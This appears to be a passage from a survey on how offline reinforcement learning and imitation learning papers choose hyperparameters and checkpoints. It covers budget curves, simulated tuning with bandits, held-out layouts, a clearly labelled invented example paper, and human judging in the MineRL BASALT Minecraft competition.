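To check these scores, the team ran every policy for 100 episodes. The predicted and true rankings had a correlation above 0.9 on most tasks for cloning and for CRR, which imitates recorded actions but favours those with a high predicted value. For these two algorithms, the best of the five policies with the highest predicted scores was often almost as good as the best of all. The scores were less reliable for D4PG, which can depart from the recorded behaviour. On the humanoid tasks, the predictions D4PG learned during training made its policies look like the best when they were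 the worst. Fitted Q evaluation reduced this error but did not remove it.

Imitation learning can't use this method directly because demonstrations come without the reward $r_t$. In preference learning, a researcher could use the learned reward instead, but this would give a high score to a policy that exploits a flaw in that reward.

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) raise a more general objection to proxies in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that any better way to judge policies than the training signal should replace that signal. This is a good reason to expect proxies to be imperfect, but it doesn't rule them out. State divergence, for example, was slow to compute even for finished policies, so it might be impractical to calculate at every training step.

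*Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) applies a proxy-only protocol, which it calls "blind model selection", to imitation. It compares the return of the blindly chosen policy with the highest return the same agent reached during training. The difference shows how much return a user without the true reward would lose. The paper's new method did best, but it used its own selection signal, while competing methods without one used the lowest policy loss. Part of its lead may therefore come from better selection rather than better imitation. Testing every method with every signal would separate the two effects.

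A researcher can also avoid choosing a checkpoint. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) recommends reporting the running average of the return at the end of training instead of the best score. The researcher still needs a way to choose hyperparameter settings.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

*RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of offline datasets, splits its tasks into two groups. Researchers may tune by running policies on nine Atari games, five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and four harder locomotion tasks. On another 37 games, four control tasks and three locomotion tasks, they have to tune without running any policies. They can, for example, find good settings on the first group, freeze them, and test a single policy on each task in the second.

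This measures what a user gets by copying published settings, without a sweep or any scoring. The test is harder when the tasks differ more. In the Control Suite split, Walker stands in an open task and walks in a closed one, and the same simulated arm inserts a ball in an open task and a peg in a closed one. Success on the closed tasks would show that settings carry over to a new task on the same body. Carrying them over to a new body is harder, as the adversarial imitation results on Humanoid showed when the settings came from other robots.

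The split also relies on researchers' honesty, because the simulators for the closed tasks still compute the reward. Other benchmarks may not require such a split. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that D4RL, another widely used collection, imposes no particular protocol, although Paine and colleagues say it has a similar split.

### What to expect from each budget

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov let users try policies on the target task but count how many they try. A researcher trains $N$ policies with random settings and measures the return of each. She then sorts the returns from lowest to highest, $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, and estimates what a user would get by trying $B$ policies at random and keeping the best:

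$$\hat\theta_B = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{B} - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{B}\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that policy $i$ is the best of the $B$ draws. (The published formula has an extra factor of $1/N$, which must be a misprint, because a budget of one should give the plain average.) A single sweep is enough to plot the expected score for every budget up to $N$. These curves come from *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), a paper on language processing.

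Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied this approach to published results for the one-legged Hopper. The table shows expected returns for four of the seven methods. CQL is a common offline algorithm, and BREMEN learns a model of the environment.

| Method | Policies trained | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 |
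| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |

CRR leads BREMEN by 106 points at a budget of four and trails it by 55 at a budget of eight. The published table skips budgets five to seven, so BREMEN may overtake CRR slightly before eight. An ordinary paper would report only the last column, where BREMEN is ahead of CRR and CQL is far ahead of cloning. But a user who can try only one or two policies would do slightly better with cloning than with CQL.

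The exact numbers depend on whether the same policy can be drawn twice, which the formula allows. Judging by the table, the three cloned policies must have scored about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. For a budget of two, the formula gives 1,969, but the table lists 2,057, the average over the three possible pairs of different policies, so it seems to have been calculated without repeated draws. With the formula as written, cloning would fall just behind CQL at a budget of three, with about 2,055 to CQL's 2,060.

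*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that the formula is biased and tends to underestimate, and derives an unbiased alternative. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov defend the original with a later comparison in which it had the smaller squared error and led to fewer wrong conclusions. For small sweeps, a researcher could plot both estimates.

A more serious limitation is that the budget counts policies and assumes the user learns the true quality of each one. In their experiments, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov averaged returns over 100 episodes and three seeds. At 100 episodes per policy, a budget of eight policies requires 800 scored episodes.

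### Simulated tuning, one episode at a time

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) count single episodes instead in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. They distinguish users who deploy one untested policy from users who test several before deployment, switch between several afterwards, or continue training after deployment. Many papers implicitly assume testing before deployment, they write, but with an unlimited number of tests. Their protocol sets a limit and simulates what a user could achieve within it:

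1. The researcher fixes a range for every hyperparameter and uses the same ranges on all datasets. Jackson and colleagues define a method as an algorithm together with its ranges, so anyone who changes a range for one task is proposing a different method.
2. She draws settings at random from these ranges, trains a policy with each, runs every policy for many episodes and stores the returns. The main experiments use 20 policies.
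3. She picks eight of the 20 policies at random to represent one user's sweep.
4. A *bandit algorithm* spends the user's budget. It decides which policy to try next from the results so far, favouring policies that have done well or that it has rarely tried, much like the rule that Li and colleagues used. Each try reveals one stored return of the chosen policy.
5. After every try, she notes the true average return of the policy that the bandit currently rates highest.
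6. She repeats steps 3 to 5 500 times and averages the results into a curve.

The researcher still needs many scored episodes, but she uses them to simulate users and grade the outcome. Each simulated user sees only as many returns as the budget allows.

Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. The strongest were ReBRAC and IQL, which both keep the policy close to the recorded actions. ReBRAC ranked first at some budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. On the datasets that didn't involve locomotion, three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth or beat cloning at any budget. Their inventors had tested them only on simulated locomotion.

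More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On one Hopper dataset, some ReBRAC policies had a mediocre average but occasionally scored higher than the steadier policies ever did. Jackson and colleagues call them *distractor policies*. Suppose a steady policy always scores 60, while five distractors each score 100 in 30% of episodes and 20 in the rest, for an average of 44. A user who has tried only the steady policy will keep it. If she then runs each distractor for one episode, there is an 83% chance that at least one scores 100 and looks better. The expected true quality of her choice drops from 60 to about 47, and she needs repeated tests to recover. This drop would not appear on a curve calculated as if the measurements were accurate.

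However, the protocol doesn't count every use of the true return. Jackson and colleagues took the hyperparameter ranges from each algorithm's original paper, and its inventors may have found those ranges by tuning on the same kind of tasks. The team also combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm because these two had done best on the nine datasets. The new algorithm was better than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the datasets, but the same nine had guided its design, so results on new tasks would be stronger evidence.

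### What changes for imitation and preference learning

In offline reinforcement learning, as in cloning, all 20 policies can learn from the same recordings, so a larger sweep takes more computing but no more human work. But in PEBBLE and similar systems, people have to judge the robot's behaviour separately for each training run. Eight runs with 700 questions each would need 5,600 answers, or more than six hours at four seconds per answer, before anyone has scored a finished policy. The horizontal axis of a budget curve should therefore show total human time, including demonstrations and comparisons, or at least the number of training labels for the whole sweep.

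Simulated feedback should also be limited to what a person can give. Someone watching a walking robot can't report a return of 4,878, but can say whether the robot fell, rate the episode from one to ten, or pick the better of two videos. The bandit should work with those answers, and they should include mistakes, as they do in B-Pref. The researcher can still use the true return to grade the selected policy.

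Eight runs with 20 checkpoints each give 160 candidates, so a user with 100 scored episodes couldn't try each one even once. The researcher could make a stopping rule part of the method, such as keeping the last checkpoint, or use a proxy to make a shortlist. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, a shortlist of five chosen by validation loss included the best of 12 checkpoints in 75% of runs, compared with 95% for RACE. A random five would include it 42% of the time.

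A budget curve for these methods should start at zero scored episodes, with a policy chosen by a proxy or at random. Unscored rollouts should be counted separately, because state divergence and adversarial imitation both use them and they can wear out or damage a physical robot. It would also help to plot the results when the user spends the same hours recording more demonstrations instead.

Users could make some choices themselves after deployment. Swazinna and colleagues train a single policy with an extra input, a number between 0 and 1. The policy copies the recorded behaviour at 0 and pursues the highest predicted reward at 1. The user starts at 0 and raises the number until the behaviour stops improving. Training the policy requires recorded rewards, but a person can set the number by watching the system. Each setting tried still takes some of the user's time and carries some risk,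 so it should count towards the budget.

### 24 of 36, then 18 of 36

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) gives an example of using separate selection and test sets. Jia compressed a robot policy from 12 network layers to eight. The smaller policy was almost exactly as accurate as the original on recorded data. But when it had to control a simulated arm to put an aubergine in a basket, it failed in all 72 episodes, while the original succeeded in 40. Jia then repaired the smaller policy by training it partly on successful episodes of the original, and had to choose a checkpoint from that training.

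The task has 24 starting layouts. Jia used 12 for selection and kept the other 12 for the final test, with three random seeds per layout, so each set had 36 episodes. The checkpoint after 8,000 training steps did best on the selection layouts. Jia committed to it before running the final test, which also included two other checkpoints for comparison.

| Policy | Selection layouts | Held-out layouts |
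|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 layers | 19 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Repaired, 6,000 steps | 20 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Repaired, 8,000 steps (chosen) | 24 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Repaired, 10,000 steps | 20 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The chosen checkpoint scored 67% on the selection layouts but 50% on the held-out layouts. The repaired policy's apparent lead over the original shrank from 14 points to 3. Jia concluded that the two policies were about equally good, and declined to report the 21 of 36 that a different checkpoint achieved in the final test.

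The selection layouts were also the layouts on which Jia had recorded the training episodes. A policy could do better on them because it had trained on them, and Jia suggests this as a reason for the policy's lead over the original. But the other two checkpoints had trained on the same layouts, and their scores hardly changed. The three checkpoints together fell from 59% to 55%, a smaller drop than the original's 53% to 47%. The chosen checkpoint's larger drop therefore looks mostly like the result of selecting a score that was high by luck, though with 36 episodes per set even a 17-point difference could be chance. A cleaner design would use separate layouts for training, selection and the final test.

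Held-out layouts correct for luck but, like fresh test episodes, they don't remove the benefit of choosing by true success. Jia scored each checkpoint considered on 36 episodes, and a user would have to do the same. Running a small number of episodes would have been worthwhile in this case, because 24 episodes with the arm were enough to show that the compressed policy was useless, which thousands of recorded steps had not shown.

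### The case for tuning on the true return anyway

Researchers have two good reasons to tune on the true return. Gulcehre and colleagues argue that doing so isolates the learning algorithm from the separate problem of choosing among its policies. The resulting score also estimates how well the method would do with perfect selection, and actual performance should approach that level as selection methods improve. If even the best configuration of a new imitation method can't make a robot walk, there is no need to look for a proxy that would select it. Early research on a method may reasonably test only how well its best configuration performs. However, Gulcehre and colleagues also note that the score overstates what users can achieve today and favours methods with many hyperparameters over methods that work reliably.

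The other defence is that comparisons remain fair if every method is treated the same way. If two methods each get 25 configurations and the same number of test episodes, both scores are too high, but the better method should still score higher.

But treating two methods equally preserves their ranking only if both gain about as much from selection, and often they don't. CRR and BREMEN had 12 policies each on Hopper, and BREMEN won, but a user who could try up to four policies would have expected more from CRR. On Humanoid, adversarial imitation far outscored cloning when both used their best settings for that robot, but fell well behind when both used settings from other robots. Changing the selection rule also reversed the ranking of two versions of the Action Chunking Transformer, though that difference was small enough to be chance.

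These reversals show that the ceiling doesn't measure what a user wants to know, but it can still be useful, and a paper can report it alongside the performance a user can expect. A paper that reports only the ceiling should say so and shouldn't claim that its method needs only demonstrations.

### A checklist applied to an invented paper

Suppose a paper introduces Stride, an imitation method for four-legged robots. According to the abstract, Stride reaches 92% of the demonstrator's return from ten demonstrations, compared with 78% for cloning. In an appendix, the researchers explain that they tried 30 configurations of Stride and five of cloning, tested 20 checkpoints of every run for ten episodes each, and reported the highest score.

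| What to report | What the Stride paper reports | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection signal for settings, checkpoints and design decisions | True return for settings and checkpoints, nothing about design | Name the signal for all three |
| Hyperparameter ranges and number of configurations | 30 configurations against five, no ranges | Use equal numbers, keep the ranges fixed across tasks and explain where they came from |
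| Human labels used for selection | No total, but the appendix implies 6,000 scored episodes for Stride and 1,000 for cloning | State the totals next to the ten demonstrations |
| Score without any scored episodes | Nothing | Choose by state divergence, and count the unscored rollouts |
| Score at several budgets | Nothing | Simulate users with, for example, 25, 100 and 500 scored episodes |
| Final test | The same episodes that decided the choice | Retrain the chosen configuration on new seeds and test it from new starting positions |
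| Ceiling | 92%, presented as ordinary performance | Label it as the result of tuning on the true return |
| Equal-reward control | Nothing | Give reinforcement learning the same demonstrations and the same number of scored episodes |

The researchers follow the checklist, try 30 configurations of both methods, and get these (equally invented) results:

| Scored episodes used for selection | Stride | Cloning |
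|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 68% |
| 100 | 70% | 73% |
| 6,000 | 86% | 76% |

According to their new abstract, Stride's best performance is higher than cloning's, but cloning works better for anyone who can score no more than about 100 episodes. Someone prepared to score 6,000 would choose Stride, unless the control shows that reinforcement learning does better with the same scores.

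## Do tasks without a reward function solve the problem?

Tasks without a reward function solve part of the problem. Without one, researchers can't automatically score hundreds of policies and keep the best. But they can still watch their policies and keep the one that looks best, and they rarely count this as supervision. BASALT, a set of four Minecraft tasks, shows both effects. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes each task in a paragraph of English, and human judges did the scoring.

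### 20 demonstrations, removed one at a time

Suppose a researcher has 20 demonstrations of a running robot and suspects that some make the trained policy worse. She trains 20 policies, leaving out a different demonstration each time, and compares each policy's true return with that of a policy trained on all 20. She then drops every demonstration whose removal raised the return and publishes the score of a policy trained on the rest.

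She used 1,050 scored test episodes, 50 for each of the 21 policies, to decide which demonstrations to drop, though her method still seems to learn from demonstrations alone. On a real task she would have no return to measure, so she couldn't tell which demonstrations to drop and would not get the improvement. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because even if all 20 demonstrations were equally good, chance differences in training would make about half of the removals look helpful.

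Choosing a learning rate by the true return has the same effect. Rohin Shah, who led the BASALT project, wrote in a newsletter that such tuning may lead researchers to overestimate methods that learn from human feedback, as it had led them to overestimate few-shot prompting. He expected such tuning to be "much harder to do" in BASALT.

The robots usually used as test tasks have another weakness. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hopper, trained on a constant reward, learned only to stay upright but still reached a return of 1,000, about a third of the expert's. In Minecraft, players pursue many different goals, so an agent can't work out the task just by surviving.

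### Four tasks described in words

The table gives the 2022 time limits. The average lengths of the human demonstrations come from *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a later collection of the benchmark's data.

| Task | What the agent must do | Time limit | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
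| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Fence in two animals of one kind next to a house, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the village's style and give a short tour of it | 12 minutes | 6.5 minutes |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent takes its picture by throwing a snowball or, from 2022, by ending the episode. A program could check whether the picture contains water, but not whether the view is scenic.

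Participants in the first contest received 40 to 80 human demonstrations per task, according to AIcrowd (2021), which hosted it. They could use any method, including a reward function they wrote themselves, but they could not take information from the simulator beyond what the agent could observe, even during training. For example, they could not use the agent's location data from the simulator to reward it for being in a village.

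To score the agents, the organisers ran them in new Minecraft worlds and recorded videos. A judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and decided which did better, or called a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned these decisions into an estimate of each agent's skill, with a margin of uncertainty. The estimate rises when the agent wins and falls when it loses, and changes more when the uncertainty is large.

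The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale. If $x$ is an agent's estimated skill on a task, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all submissions, its score is

$$\frac{x-m}{\max(s,1)}.$$

The lower limit of 1 keeps tiny differences from deciding the contest. If the submissions were nearly equal, with $s = 0.2$, an agent 0.3 above the mean would get 0.3 instead of 1.5. The final score is the average over the four tasks.

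### Hand-written scripts in first place

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The winning team, KAIROS, trained a network on 82,000 hand-labelled images to recognise things like caves and animals. A policy trained by behavioural cloning steered the agent to a suitable place, and hand-written scripts carried out much of the rest of the task. KAIROS won because of its score of 2.81 on the waterfall task. On each of the other three tasks, it scored within 0.2 of the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline.

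The second team, obsidian, trained its agent on the demonstrations alone, using a recent imitation method, IQ-Learn, and a network with memory. The third, NotYourRL, also submitted an agent trained by imitation. Shah and colleagues report in their retrospective that even on FindCave, the task they had meant to be easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2022 contest attracted 63 teams and 504 submissions, up from 37 and 271. Part of the increase probably came from a new introductory task that did have a reward. Participants could now start from VPT, a large pretrained network that could already move around in Minecraft. The controls were also closer to a human player's. According to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022), agents now had to open the inventory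 screen to craft objects.

The judges also compared the agents with two expert players and with an agent that acted at random.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Second human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
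| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

On this scale, GoUp's agents scored a little over halfway between random play and the weaker human. Like the previous winner, GoUp combined trained image detectors with scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most similar to its situation and copied what the player did next. The voggite team improved cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring out the water.

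Two teams that worked on learning from human preferences won research prizes, but their agents scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the cloning baseline. The contest rewarded any method that worked, and so far those have mostly been imitation and scripts. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well preference learning works when nobody can tune it on a true reward.

### Choosing by eye

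The missing reward made development harder because participants couldn't easily tell whether a change had helped. Shah and colleagues list this as one likely reason their BASALT contest drew fewer submissions than a similar one with a reward function. Users with a real task have the same difficulty, so BASALT is realistic in this respect.

Without a reward function, teams judged their agents by watching them. NotYourRL trained a reward model on automatically generated comparisons, and it picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. But the team saw no improvement in the behaviour of the agent trained on this reward, so they submitted the one trained by imitation instead. Preference accuracy was misleading here, as it had been on simulated robots.

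Obsidian changed a few settings between tasks, mainly the network size and the length of the training sequences. The team reports that longer sequences helped particularly on the waterfall task, so it must have compared agents trained with different lengths. The organisers also tuned their own cloning baseline, but AIcrowd doesn't state how they judged the results.

A user with a real task could do all of this, so choosing by eye doesn't produce unrealistic scores the way choosing by the true return does. But nobody counts the work. Watching five episodes from each of 20 FindCave checkpoints takes up to five hours. The rules allowed ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks together, but only feedback given during training counted toward the limit. KAIROS's image labels, which would have taken about 23 hours at one second per image, did not count either.

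Counting it would require teams to report how long they watched their agents and what they decided as a result. One of the organisers was asked whether the benchmark would require researchers to disclose how much task-specific feedback they had used. He thought it probably would not, and expected readers to be able to work out the amount from the published method. That may be possible for labels used in training, but papers seldom report the time researchers spent watching videos of their agents.

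### Ways around the missing reward

Minecraft still keeps track of every block and animal, so a participant could write a rough score for a task from the simulator's internal data. She could tune her hyperparameters on that score and put only the resulting values in her training code. The organisers guarded against cheating by reading the code of the top submissions and retraining the agents, but neither check would reveal where a learning rate came from, and the retrained agent would behave just like the submitted one. One organiser acknowledged this loophole in an online discussion, but thought that using it would be difficult and not worth the effort.

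The organisers checked contest participants' code, but researchers who use BASALT as a benchmark have to be trusted to follow the rules. The published protocol also gives them more freedom. Milani and colleagues require agents to act on images alone, but in an appendix they allow researchers to read other information from the environment "for developing purposes". They don't say whether this includes choosing settings. If it does, researchers may choose settings using some of the information that the contest rules excluded even from training.

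The protocol also lists, for each task, the 11 Minecraft worlds used in the final test. Because the worlds are fixed, a researcher can compare her agent with existing recordings of other agents in the same worlds. But she can also watch her own checkpoints there before submitting one, so she may choose a checkpoint that happens to do well in those worlds.

Participants could legitimately tune on other Minecraft tasks that do have a reward, such as chopping trees, and Shah and colleagues suggested using those rewards to simulate human comparisons. Researchers can also track simple proxies such as movement and block placement, because an agent that never moves won't find a cave and one that never places a block can't have built a house. Milani and colleagues suggest monitoring such counts during training but warn against optimising them, since an agent could easily raise them without doing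 the task.

They also hope that others will train models to predict the judges' decisions. An accurate model would give researchers quick feedback between human evaluations. It would also let them go back to scoring hundreds of checkpoints automatically, though with a learned reward that may be flawed. Every method tuned with the model would then be partly supervised by the human comparisons used to train it.

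### 273 hours of judging

Human judging costs too much for the kind of sweep that researchers run in robot simulators, and price alone prevents most selection on the official score. Shah and colleagues originally expected to pay about $100 per submission. In 2022, according to Milani and colleagues, the judges worked for 273 hours and the organisers spent $14,849, which paid for 3,049 usable comparisons of 17 agents, including the humans and the baselines. That is about $218 per agent per task. At that price, evaluating 25 configurations on one task would cost about $5,500, and evaluating 500 checkpoints would cost about $109,000.

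The judgements are also noisy. In 2021, 80% of comparisons ended in a draw, and the top three teams were so close that a second evaluation might have changed their order. Participants could see a public ranking during the contest, but it relied on too few comparisons and differed completely from the final one, so it would have been little help in choosing between agents.

To improve the judging in 2022, the organisers tested the judges' knowledge of Minecraft, made them explain each decision, and threw out 417 poor answers. Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, although Milani and colleagues note that some of the difference may be due to the change from a few hired contractors to a large online workforce.

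Because judging is expensive, the contests scored only one trained agent per team and task. The organisers retrained the finalists to check for cheating, but the ranking depended on the agents originally submitted. A team could therefore train several agents with the same settings and submit whichever turned out best. To compare learning methods fairly, judges would have to score several training runs of each, which would multiply the cost.

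The scores also depend on which other agents took part, so comparing KAIROS's 0.67 in 2021 with GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 can't establish whether agents improved.

The 2023 dataset makes further comparisons cheaper. It contains nearly 14,000 videos (361 hours) of people doing the tasks, along with the judges' decisions and recordings of the 17 agents. A researcher can ask judges to compare a new agent with these recordings without paying to rate the old agents again. The judges also answered more specific questions, and their answers can show what an agent lacks. For example, GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures.

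### From Minecraft to real robots

The organisers presented the dataset again, as *BEDD* (2024), at a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference. It is unclear how much researchers have used it since.

Tests on physical robots are much like BASALT, because a real arm has no built-in reward function either. Mandlekar and colleagues found it impractical to test every checkpoint on their robot. But Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 real rollouts to check a proxy metric, and a laboratory that can run that many could also use them to pick its best checkpoint and publish the score it got in those same rollouts.
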